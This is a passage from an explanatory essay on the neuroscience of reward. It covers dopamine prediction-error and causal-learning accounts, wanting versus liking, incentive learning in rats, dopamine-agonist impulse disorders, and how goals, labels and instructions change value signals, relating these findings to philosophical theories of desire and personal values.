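A forward-looking mouse would reach the same answer by noticing that sugar followed 8 of the 10 bells. The two methods give different answers if the experimenter adds 8 drops of sugar without the bell. The forward-looking estimate stays at 0.8, but a mouse looking back from the sugar would find that only half of the drops followed a bell, which makes the bell a weaker candidate for the cause.

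In the full model, a cue can also become an event worth explaining once the animal has learned that the cue causes reward. The model therefore predicts a dopamine response to a trained cue, as the prediction-error account does. Jeong and her colleagues argue that most earlier experiments could not distinguish the two accounts, so they designed eleven tests in mice where the predictions differed and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

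In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, whereas prediction errors should have started high and fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were probably not just slowly learning that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although a drop that comes sooner than expected should cause a larger prediction error.

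In other tests, a sound came 3 seconds before sugar. When Jeong and colleagues stopped giving the sugar, the mice soon stopped licking at the sound, but it still raised dopamine. This fits a memory of what used to come before sugar better than a standard forecast of sugar, which would have fallen to zero. In the last test, they suppressed dopamine neurons during the interval between the second of two cues and the reward. Under the standard model, the mice should not have learned, but all of them did.

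Defenders of prediction errors reply that these tests rule out only simple versions of the theory. The Transmitter's essay adds that the causal model does not reproduce the teleport results, and can explain why dopamine dips more when a more likely reward fails to arrive only with extra assumptions. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on the causal model, made the fair complaint to The Transmitter that prediction-error models can be adjusted to fit any data, and that no single version fits all the known results.

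### Extra water, with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the causal model by giving mice extra rewards. They first trained the mice with one odour on 40% of trials, followed by water 75% of the time, and a second odour on 20% of trials, never followed by water. Nothing happened on the remaining 40%. For some mice, they then gave water without warning on 75% of the previously empty trials. Other mice got the same extra water, but a third odour came before it.

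In both groups, only half of the water now followed the first odour. The odour was therefore an equally weak candidate when inferring backward from the water to its cause, so the causal model predicts the same fall in the dopamine response to the odour in both groups. A common measure of how informative a cue is, the chance of water with the cue minus the chance without it, also fell equally in both groups, from 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

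Mice that got extra water without warning licked less at the first odour, while those whose extra water was announced licked as much as before. The dopamine response to the odour fell in both groups, but much less when the extra water was announced. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for the causal model, and none produced this pattern.

A prediction-error model can produce this result if the mice also learn the value of waiting between trials. The error at the odour is the odour's value minus the value of the moment just before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odour has a value of 0.7 and waiting has a value of 0.2, so the error is 0.5. If extra water may arrive at any moment during the wait, the value of waiting rises, say to 0.4, and the error falls to 0.3. If an odour always announces the extra water, that odour ends the wait a few seconds before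 the water arrives, so the water adds less to the value of waiting. Waiting might then have a value of 0.25, and the error would be 0.45.

Namboodiri's complaint applies here too, because the result depends on how the modeller describes the wait. A standard version that gives the wait no value predicts no change in either group. The version that worked best divides the wait into an early part and a part in which the next trial seems close. But the team also trained artificial neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone, and the networks developed a similar division without anyone building it in, which makes the explanation less arbitrary. The experiment is strong evidence against the 2022 causal model, but it doesn't explain all eleven earlier results.

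The dispute matters less for values than for the theory of learning, since on both accounts dopamine helps the animal learn about the world. It does matter for Schroeder's account of desire, however. Jeong and colleagues count punishments among the events whose causes are worth learning, so a painful shock could produce the signal, just as a drop of sugar could. Producing the signal in response to a shock would not mean that a person wanted the shock. If Jeong and colleagues are right, Schroeder would need some other signal to distinguish what people desire from what they only need to understand.

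### A signal that also moves the animal

In the standard theory, dopamine affects behaviour only by changing what the animal has learned. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that it also affects behaviour immediately. They noticed that in the experiment with extra water, water followed the first odour just as often in every phase, yet the mice licked less when their dopamine response to that odour was smaller. The licking seemed to depend on the prediction error the odour caused, not only on how much water it predicted.

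They then looked at single trials from that experiment and several earlier ones. Even on the last day of training, when the mice had little left to learn about the odour, they licked more on trials when the odour caused a larger dopamine response (the average correlation was 0.33 in 14 mice). Dopamine sometimes also peaked between trials, without any cue, and in most phases the mice licked more in the quarter-second after such a peak than in the quarter-second before.

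These correlations could have another cause, such as how alert the mouse was. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which another group suppressed dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials. The mice licked less on those trials. Hennig and colleagues simulated learners whose licking depended directly on the error, and these showed the same difference. Simulated learners whose licking depended only on learned value didn't, because a change in learning would affect all later trials alike.

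In a different experiment, however, stimulating dopamine neurons during a cue that never brought reward did not make mice lick. Dopamine seems to directly strengthen an animal's response to something it already expects to be good, which fits the evidence that dopamine contributes to wanting.

Some researchers go further and doubt that the bursts are mainly about learning. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured tiny movements in mice whose heads were held still. They found that one group of dopamine neurons was active when the mice pushed forwards and another when they pushed backwards, whether or not the mice could predict a reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that in the tail of the striatum, dopamine strengthens actions that a mouse has often repeated, whatever they are worth. These results make it unlikely that dopamine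 has a single function throughout the brain. They also make it less plausible that dopamine measures value, because an animal can push hard or repeat an action without getting anything good.

### Which reward is coming

A learner that stores only the learned value V can't tell a banana pellet from an equally good chocolate one, so its prediction error would be zero if someone swapped them. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, review studies in rats and people and conclude that dopamine responds to such swaps, and that its signals carry much richer information than overall value. For example, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found that patterns of activity across rats' dopamine neurons, and in the human midbrain,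 reflected which event had differed from what was expected.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, removed reward altogether. They played rats pairs of sounds that had no connection with food. Sound A always came before sound B, and C before D. At first every sound raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The responses shrank with repetition, which loss of novelty alone could explain, but they shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound.

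Tests on two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers reversed the order of the sounds, the responses to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had heard both many times. When they kept the order but changed the pairs, so that D followed A and B followed C, the response to the second sound rose again. The rats were still hearing one familiar sound after another, so the signal must have depended on which sound they expected.

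Costa and colleagues later paired B with food and then played A, which had never come before food. Normal rats checked the food port more during A than during C, apparently because A made them expect B and B made them expect food. Rats with the outer part of the OFC switched off did not make this inference, though they still distinguished B from D. But in the normal rats, dopamine rose about as much for A as for C during this test, even though their behaviour showed that they expected more from A.

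Stimulation experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn links between events. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events went together. The rats learned to associate each cue with whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. The effect of a dopamine burst may depend on what the animal is learning when it occurs, which could explain the seemingly conflicting finding that mice will press a lever, and even endure shocks, for dopamine stimulation. The mice triggered the stimulation by their own action, while the rats received it in the middle of a sequence of other events.

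These findings link reward learning more closely to outcome representation. If dopamine errors also concern the identity of events, the same signal can help teach a rat both how good a lever is and that the lever brings food specifically. Theorists often assumed that dopamine could teach only the lever's value, and that the rat needed a separate process to learn which outcome the lever brought.

The dopamine signal is still distinct from the representation. The brain can register an error about which sound came next only if it already expects a particular sound, and experiments that switch off the OFC suggest that using such expectations depends partly on that region. The representation is also distinct from a value. The rats had learned that A led to B while neither was worth anything to them, and A became attractive only after B predicted food. This learning doesn't require grasp either,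 since a rat can know that a sound leads to food without any idea of what food does for it.

### When a drug changes what people pursue

Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some of them develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) reports that, among 3,090 patients, 17.1% of those taking an agonist had at least one of these four problems, compared with 6.9% of those who were not.

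Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed patients over time in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. They estimated that, among patients who began without such a disorder, 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs, which makes it much more likely that the drugs were responsible.

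The prediction-error account offers a possible explanation. An agonist acts on dopamine receptors all the time, so it may hide the dips that normally follow a disappointment. Suppose a slot machine costs £1 a play and pays out £5 one time in ten. A player gains £4 on a tenth of plays and loses £1 on the rest, for an average loss of 50p, and someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises will end up with a learned value of about −0.5. If bad surprises have only a quarter of their normal effect, the value settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

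0.1 × (4 − V) = 0.25 × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives a V of about 0.54. The machine now seems worth playing, although the player loses as much money as before and may know it. The numbers are invented. The explanation is also incomplete, because most patients on agonists do not become gamblers. An agonist might also increase wanting directly.

Dopamine can also influence moral choices in healthy people. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers either a drug or a placebo, then offered them money in exchange for painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. The volunteer kept the money in both cases. Most people want more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced this difference. Citalopram, which acts on serotonin, had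 a stronger effect and made people less willing to accept money for shocks to either person.

Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt, so levodopa seems to have changed how much the stranger's pain counted against the money. That is a change in value in the economist's sense, but it is much less clear that people's personal values changed. A single dose wears off within hours, and the researchers measured people's choices, not whether they still thought it wrong to hurt a stranger for profit. People could make the same choices while caring about others as much as ever, if that concern temporarily had less influence on what they chose.

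The Parkinson's studies have a similar limit, because they counted what patients did, not what patients thought important. Suppose a patient starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist, hides the bank statements from his wife, and insists throughout that his family's security matters far more to him than any win. When his doctor stops the drug, the urge fades and he is relieved. On Watson's view, his values never changed. Someone who thinks values are feelings could reply that he did value gambling for a while, since it excited him, but would still have to explain why he fought the excitement and never tried to give up his concern for his family.

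A second patient on the same drug might take up painting. She paints until four in the morning, thinks it the most worthwhile thing she has ever done, and is upset when her doctor suggests a lower dose. Her urge may have the same chemical cause as the teacher's, but it is harder to say that only her urges have changed, because she endorses what she is doing. Her judgement might also depend on the drug, so the best time to ask her is after the dose has come down. If she then stops painting and can't see why she valued it, the drug probably caused both the urge and her high opinion of painting. If she still chooses to paint and can stop easily, painting has become one of her values, and it no longer matters much that a drug got her started.

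## Wanting something without knowing what makes it good

A patient who gambles because of a dopamine drug may feel strongly drawn to a slot machine that he thinks is a waste of money. A rat looking for salt, by contrast, presumably has no opinion about salt and doesn't know that its body needs sodium. If the rat still wants salt when it is short of it, an animal can be motivated to seek something without knowing what makes that thing good for it.

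### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge judges how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face and movements. A rat that tastes sugar water sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. If the taste is disgusting, it gapes, shakes its head and flails its forelimbs. Researchers film these reactions and count them in slow motion. *Food Addiction and Binge Eating* explains that researchers first used the method to study people and later adapted it for rodents.

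Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks because these reactions may occur without conscious pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that rats make similar faces at sweet tastes after surgery disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem, as do babies born without most of the forebrain. So the expression shows that some part of the brain registers the taste as good, but it doesn't show that the rat or baby consciously enjoys it.

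"Wanting", which Berridge also calls incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. The smell of frying onions may draw someone into a café they had meant to walk past. Much of the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately comes from research on dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier studies and tested rats whose dopamine they had depleted. They concluded that dopamine may give rewards their pull, but that it is not responsible for the pleasure of a taste or for learning what predicts it.

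Their conclusion about learning is still disputed because of evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but the one about pleasure has held up better. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, while blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters how much the rats seem to like the taste.

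Pleasure depends on much smaller sites. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens' output. The brain's own opioids, which are chemically related to morphine, make tastes more pleasant when they act there. Experimenters have also increased rats' positive facial reactions by injecting tiny amounts of morphine into the accumbens.

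Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction as a growth in wanting alone. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) summarises their theory that bingeing on a drug such as heroin or cocaine makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and its cues for a long time afterwards. A former user who sees a syringe may feel a surge of wanting long after withdrawal has ended, even if she neither gets nor expects much pleasure from the drug and sincerely wishes to abstain.

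### From disgust to attraction

An addict's wanting could still come from pleasures the drug gave in the past. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge therefore looked for wanting that didn't come from past pleasure. They trained twelve rats using a metal lever that came out of the wall as a sound played. Each time, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

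The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state these laboratory animals had never been in. The next day they brought out the levers without any squirts.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They didn't treat the other two levers any differently, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Most of the rats also began to lick their paws or stick out their tongues while the salt lever was out, as if they could already taste something good. They got the salt itself only later that day, and now they liked it. After the rats had had free access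 to salt for several days, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very strong solution again.

A learner that stores only a single value for each cue could not do this. The salt lever's V was negative and would have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt in its new state. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) infer that the lever must have reminded the rats of saltiness, not only of something nasty. The rats therefore represented the outcome, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they grasped what salt would do for them. An innate circuit could make the thought of saltiness attractive whenever hormones signal a shortage of sodium.

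Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that cells make after being active, in the brains of a separate set of rats. In rats that encountered the lever while short of salt, Fos rose steeply in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. The shortage alone produced no significant rise in the ventral tegmental area, so the response there seems to have required both the lever and the shortage. Average Fos levels in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also more than tripled, but with so few animals the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

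The rats' experience may not have been as new as it seemed. Steven Byrnes points out in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that they may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when they were short of it, and applied this to a much stronger taste. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit is more likely, but the experiment doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

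### When rats have to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite result. In the version that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats should now have wanted the sugar water much more than the pellets, yet they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

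Other rats had received sugar water and pellets in the same cage beforehand, without having to do anything for them. Those that had been hungry then behaved like the first group, but those that had been thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. These rats had learned through direct experience how good something is in a particular bodily state, which Dickinson and Balleine call "incentive learning".

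Changes in hunger had similar effects. Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were hungry, without delivering any food. These rats pressed slowly unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing fast when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a replication of this second result, although the effect of having eaten the food while full depended on how much training the rats had received.

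Sickness illustrates this most clearly, because people can describe it. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. After that he knew watermelon disgusted him, and could have stayed away from the stalls.

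Balleine and Dickinson produced the same sequence in rats. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. When the rats next had access to the lever, only those that had tasted the sugar water again since being sick pressed it less.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla questioned whether this second taste was necessary. His rats reduced whichever action had earned the food that later made them ill, even though they had not eaten that food since the illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that the results differed because the cages did. In their own earlier work, rats had to push open a flap to reach the food after pressing the lever. Rescorla's rats had no flap to open, so their actions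 came closer to the food.

To test this, Balleine and colleagues taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar water as the reward, they injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, right away. The other half got it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar water. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats made ill right after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but both groups performed the first action equally often. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill right after the session, and those that then tasted the sugar water again cut back on the first action too.

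A rat can therefore become reluctant to take the last step towards a food and still keep taking the first. Balleine had seen something similar in rats that had been trained while hungry and were now full. They pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

### How both results can hold

In *Motivational control of goal directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine explain the difference by proposing two kinds of motivation. In the first, cues affect behaviour according to whether their reward suits the animal's present state, even if the animal has never had the reward in that state. In the second, the animal acts on its knowledge of what its actions bring about, and it has to learn the value of the outcome by experience. The salt lever engaged the first process, since the squirt came whatever the rat did, while the lever for sugar water mainly engaged the second.

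An experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, which Byrnes summarises in simplified form, makes it less likely that salt is a special case. Rats could drink salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water and the other door opened by itself. For the rest it was the other way round. When the experimenters disconnected the lever and made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed it equally often. They pressed more if they had drunk more salt water in that cage. Needing salt seems to have made the rats generally eager in a place they associated with salt, without directing them to the action that had produced it.

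Drugs can also separate the two processes. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, 2011) tested flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Normally, a sound that has come before sugar water makes a rat go to the sugar dispenser and press harder on a lever that also earns sugar. Flupenthixol eliminated both effects.

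They then trained rats to work for sugar water three hours after a meal, and later let them drink it 23 hours after a meal, with some of the rats on the drug. Judging by how fast the rats licked, hunger made the sugar more pleasant even for those on the drug, but the drug stopped hunger from increasing their visits to the dispenser. The next day, with the drug out of their systems, rats from both groups worked harder for sugar. The drugged rats had therefore learned the value of sugar when they were hungry, even though their dopamine receptors were blocked at the time.

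These results favour two processes, but there are other ways to divide them. Dayan and Berridge mention a proposal that a rat planning an action foresees that sugar water will be good when it is thirsty, but is unsure because it has never tasted any in that state. On this account, the rat keeps pressing the wrong lever because its habit is more certain than its correct prediction, until tasting the sugar water removes the doubt.

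Byrnes puts more weight on timing. In the salt experiment the squirt followed the cue immediately, whereas the rats that worked for food had to press a lever, walk across and open a flap. He thinks the brain makes bodily predictions, such as expecting a salty mouthful, mainly about what is about to happen, but attaches a general sense that a plan is good to much earlier steps. A man who wants to impress a woman by getting a job may find it worthwhile to spell-check a cover letter, but his heart doesn't race while he does it. The evidence from the chained actions fits this well. On either account, the appeal of something close at hand can change with the state of the body while longer plans still rely on old information.

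### A value rescaled by the body

Thirst makes water more rewarding, and according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that a bodily state changes the pull of a learned cue for the reward in the same way. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formula with a number κ (kappa) for the present state of the body and brain, which acts on the learned value at the moment the cue appears. They give two versions:

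wanting = κr + γV(next)

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned worth of the reward that the cue directly signals. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so both versions give the ordinary learned value.

The second version can turn aversion into attraction. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and nothing of value follows the salt. A mild shortage with a κ of 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, so wanting is −0.2 and the rat still avoids the lever, though less strongly. A severe shortage with a κ of 5 adds ln 5, or about 1.6, so wanting is 0.3 and the rat approaches. The learned value stays at −1.3, so the lever can lose its appeal without any new learning as soon as the body has enough sodium.

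Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse an aversion, but it would put the options in the wrong order. The table shows three invented salt solutions.

| Solution | Learned value | Multiplied by −1 | With 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Multiplication would make the most disgusting solution the most attractive, but Zhang and colleagues think it more realistic that the least disgusting one usually remains the best.

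Zhang and colleagues use the first version for drugs that strengthen an existing attraction. In their experiment, a first cue was followed by a second cue and then sugar. If the sugar has a value of 1 and γ is 0.8, the second cue's pull is 1 in the normal state and 3 if a drug raises κ to 3. Sugar doesn't immediately follow the first cue, so that cue's pull is 0.8 whatever κ is. The researchers had given some rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month before recording from the ventral pallidum. The earlier doses and a fresh one mainly strengthened its response to the second cue, not to the first cue or the sugar. This fits their model better than the idea that amphetamine simply makes sugar more pleasant or improves the rats' predictions.

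Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped build the model, say it describes the change without explaining it. The modeller has to choose κ for each state and apply the κ for salt to the salt lever, not the sugar lever. The brain can only do the same if it represents which reward each lever predicts, and the formula doesn't include that step. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's idea of drive to salt. This approach has the advantage of linking the value of a salty taste to how far sodium has fallen below its set point.

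The salt results also matter for the philosophers' theories of desire. Pober ties desire to the reward that the brain predicts. If that means the value stored during training, his theory implies that the rats didn't want salt when they ran to the lever. To avoid this, he would have to say that the brain can make a fresh prediction from the body's present state. Schroeder's theory fits the results more easily because it ties desire to how the brain responds to the desired thing itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. In rats that lacked sodium, these neurons responded to salt even more strongly than they had responded to sugar.

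### Emotional behaviour without a cortex

If an innate circuit can make a cue attractive, the cortex may not be necessary. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study of rats whose neocortex had been surgically removed. When these rats were short of salt, they still changed their response to something they had learned about it. So such changes can occur without the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), though it may contribute to them in healthy rats.

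In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Björn Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support feeling and emotional behaviour largely by itself. He described children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cortex before birth and have fluid in its place. Merker spent a week with five of their families. The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they were not. They responded differently to familiar people and strangers, and some had favourite tunes or toys.

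Critics reply that most of these children have some cortex left, which might do more than its size suggests. Merker answered that the surviving patches are often in visual areas, yet the children usually hear better than they see. Critics also say that parents may read too much into a smile, and that a week of observation can't replace a controlled test. A brain that developed without a cortex may have reorganised itself, so its abilities don't necessarily show what the brainstem does in other people. And as with the rats' faces, the children's emotional behaviour doesn't prove that they feel anything.

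These replies weaken Merker's view of consciousness more than they weaken the case against grasp. A child who brightens at one tune but not another has a preference, whether or not a remnant of cortex helps produce it, and the child is very unlikely to know what makes the tune good.

### Attraction, goals and personal values

To be attracted to something, an animal needs only a representation of the outcome and a body in the right state. Attraction can reverse overnight, so it is also a poor guide to what an animal has found good in the past or to what a person would say matters.

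Goals require more knowledge, because a rat generally has to know how good sugar water is when it is thirsty before it will work for it in that state. The rat can know this without understanding why the drink is good. Two other researchers failed to find incentive learning when they used weaker sugar water, and thirsty rats worked for it without ever having drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suspect that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty. If they are right, the rats judged the drink by its taste. An animal that knew why water is good for it would have expected strong sugar water to help too.

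People can sometimes come to want something before they have experienced its benefits. A runner whose doctor tells her that she is dangerously low on sodium will swallow salt tablets she has never enjoyed, and would accept a salty broth instead. Understanding what salt does gives her this new goal, but only because she already wants to be well.

Personal values are further removed from these experiments, since a value such as honesty has no taste and no hormone signals a lack of it. Incentive learning may still have a counterpart, though. A man who thinks that caring for the dying is among the most worthwhile things anyone can do might volunteer at a hospice, feel little for the first month, and then find he can't imagine giving it up. Watson would have said in 1975 that the man valued the work from the start. Scheffler thinks that valuing something also involves being open to emotion about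 it, so on his view the man may have come to value the work only after doing it for a while.

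## How goals, descriptions and self-control change what is rewarding

A new hospice volunteer who thinks of washing a dying patient as an act of kindness may find it far more rewarding than one who thinks of it as a dirty job. These ideas might influence only what the volunteers say about the work afterwards, or they might change the reward signal itself. If they change the signal, reward can't be a basis for values that is independent of people's understanding.

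### Choosing the best and choosing the worst

Molinaro and Collins hold that every reward depends on a goal. It is easier to test whether goals change the brain activity that researchers call a value signal. In most imaging studies of choice, people pick the item they like best, so their choice is both the most rewarding item and the right answer. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from correctness. Thirty volunteers rated consumer goods from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them, then saw sets of four in the scanner. They picked the item they liked most in one half of the session and the item they liked least in the other.

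Suppose a volunteer rated the four goods in a set 9, 7, 5 and 3. When the task is to find the worst, lower-rated items fit the goal better, so we can score each item's fit as 10 minus its rating. Relative value is the chosen item's score minus the average of the other three, and overall value is the average of all four.

| | Choose the best | Choose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the chosen item | 9 | 3 |
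| Relative reward value | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Relative goal value | 9 − 5 = 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Overall reward value | 6 | 6 |
| Overall goal value | 6 | 4 |

Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rose with relative goal value but showed no significant relation to relative reward value. A search of the rest of the brain found no region that tracked relative reward value, even with a lenient statistical threshold. When a set was attractive, the volunteers were faster at choosing the best item and slower at choosing the worst. The goal had the same effect in a separate group, who knew they would receive one of the products.

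The same regions were still more active for attractive sets, whichever task the volunteers were doing, and volunteers said they liked these sets more. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people automatically appraise the options while choosing.

The result makes many earlier studies harder to interpret. If people always choose the best item, activity that seems to show how much better that item is may instead show how clearly it is the right answer. Some of the imaging evidence for a common scale has this problem. The recordings from monkeys may avoid it, since Frömer and colleagues accept that single cells could use a different code from the one they found in scans. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum also depended on how each person compared options. Some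 people compare two options feature by feature, while others compare their overall worth, and the striatal signal matched whichever method best explained the person's choices.

A reward theorist can reply that volunteers find it rewarding to get the answer right. When one item is obviously the worst, people feel confident about choosing it, and Frömer and colleagues acknowledge that confidence is pleasant and has its own links to these regions. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) treats confidence as one more kind of value. This reply is plausible, but if it is right, the reward depends on the instruction. The volunteers did not want to own the item rated 3 any more than before, and it became the right answer only because they understood what the researchers wanted.

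### Cheese, body odour and expensive wine

The same outcome can be more or less pleasant depending on how it is described. In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005) gave twelve people a cheesy-smelling chemical while a screen showed either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". On average, people rated the smell close to neutral (−0.10) with the cheese label and −0.86 with the body odor label, which was worse than a smell labelled "burned plastic" (−0.49). Activity in the amygdala and where the medial OFC meets the anterior cingulate cortex correlated with these ratings.

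People's ratings of the smell's strength hardly differed between the labels, and when the researchers measured breathing in a separate group, the labels had no effect on how people inhaled. Both findings suggest that people did not sniff less when they expected body odour.

The labels also changed how people rated clean air, which scored 0.02 when labelled as cheese and −0.40 when labelled as body odour. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the words themselves, or from a smell that people imagined when they read them. But the gap was wider for the real smell (0.76, against 0.42 for clean air), and amygdala activity followed the ratings only with the real smell, so the words probably also changed the response to the chemical. *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels* reports, however, that labels strongly influence how people describe smells but not how well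 they can tell them apart.

Price works in a similar way. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned people as they tasted what they believed were five wines at five prices. There were only three wines, one presented at both $5 and $45 and another at both $10 and $90. People said the same wine tasted better at the higher price, and their medial OFC was also more active. The difference in brain activity makes it less likely that they were only being polite about expensive wine.

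Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, said in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* that it makes sense for the brain to do this. Price and quality usually go together, so the price is evidence about the wine, and a few drops on the tongue provide little other evidence. In *How context alters value* (2017), Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues later gave people identical wines with different prices and found that the brain's valuation regions and the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, produced the effect together.

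For the price to influence drinkers, they must not only represent the wine but also believe that expensive wine tends to be better. That is a belief about what makes wine good, though it misled them here. However, these experiments measured only how much people liked a smell or a taste, not whether they would work harder for it or learn more from it.

### Learning from instructions

Instructions can also change learning. Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, showed volunteers two images. A mild electric shock followed one about a third of the time and never followed the other. The images swapped roles three times. The researchers told one group about each swap and left the other group to learn from the shocks.

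The researchers tracked what the volunteers expected by measuring how well their skin conducted electricity, which increases when people sweat slightly. In the group that knew about the swaps, this response reversed straight after each announcement, before any shock had followed the newly dangerous image. To describe this, Atlas and colleagues added a number ρ (rho) to a standard learning model. It sets how far the two images exchange their learned values when the announcement comes:

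V(A) ← (1 − ρ)V(A) + ρV(B)

The value of image B changes in the same way, using the old value of A. Here a positive V means the person expects a shock. In the informed group, the best estimate of ρ was about 0.94. If image A had a value of 0.30 and image B a value of 0, the announcement would lower A to 0.018 and raise B to 0.282. In the other group, ρ was 0 and the learning rate was about 0.04. At that rate, an image that had become safe would have to appear about sixteen times to lose half its value, but it appeared only eight times before the roles changed again.

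In the informed group, activity in the striatum and OFC followed expectations, which changed with the announcements. The amygdala did not respond to the announcements and followed the shocks in much the same way in both groups. So verbal information affects some of the regions that learn from punishment, but perhaps not all of them. The sweating response still reversed, even though the amygdala signal was slower to change.

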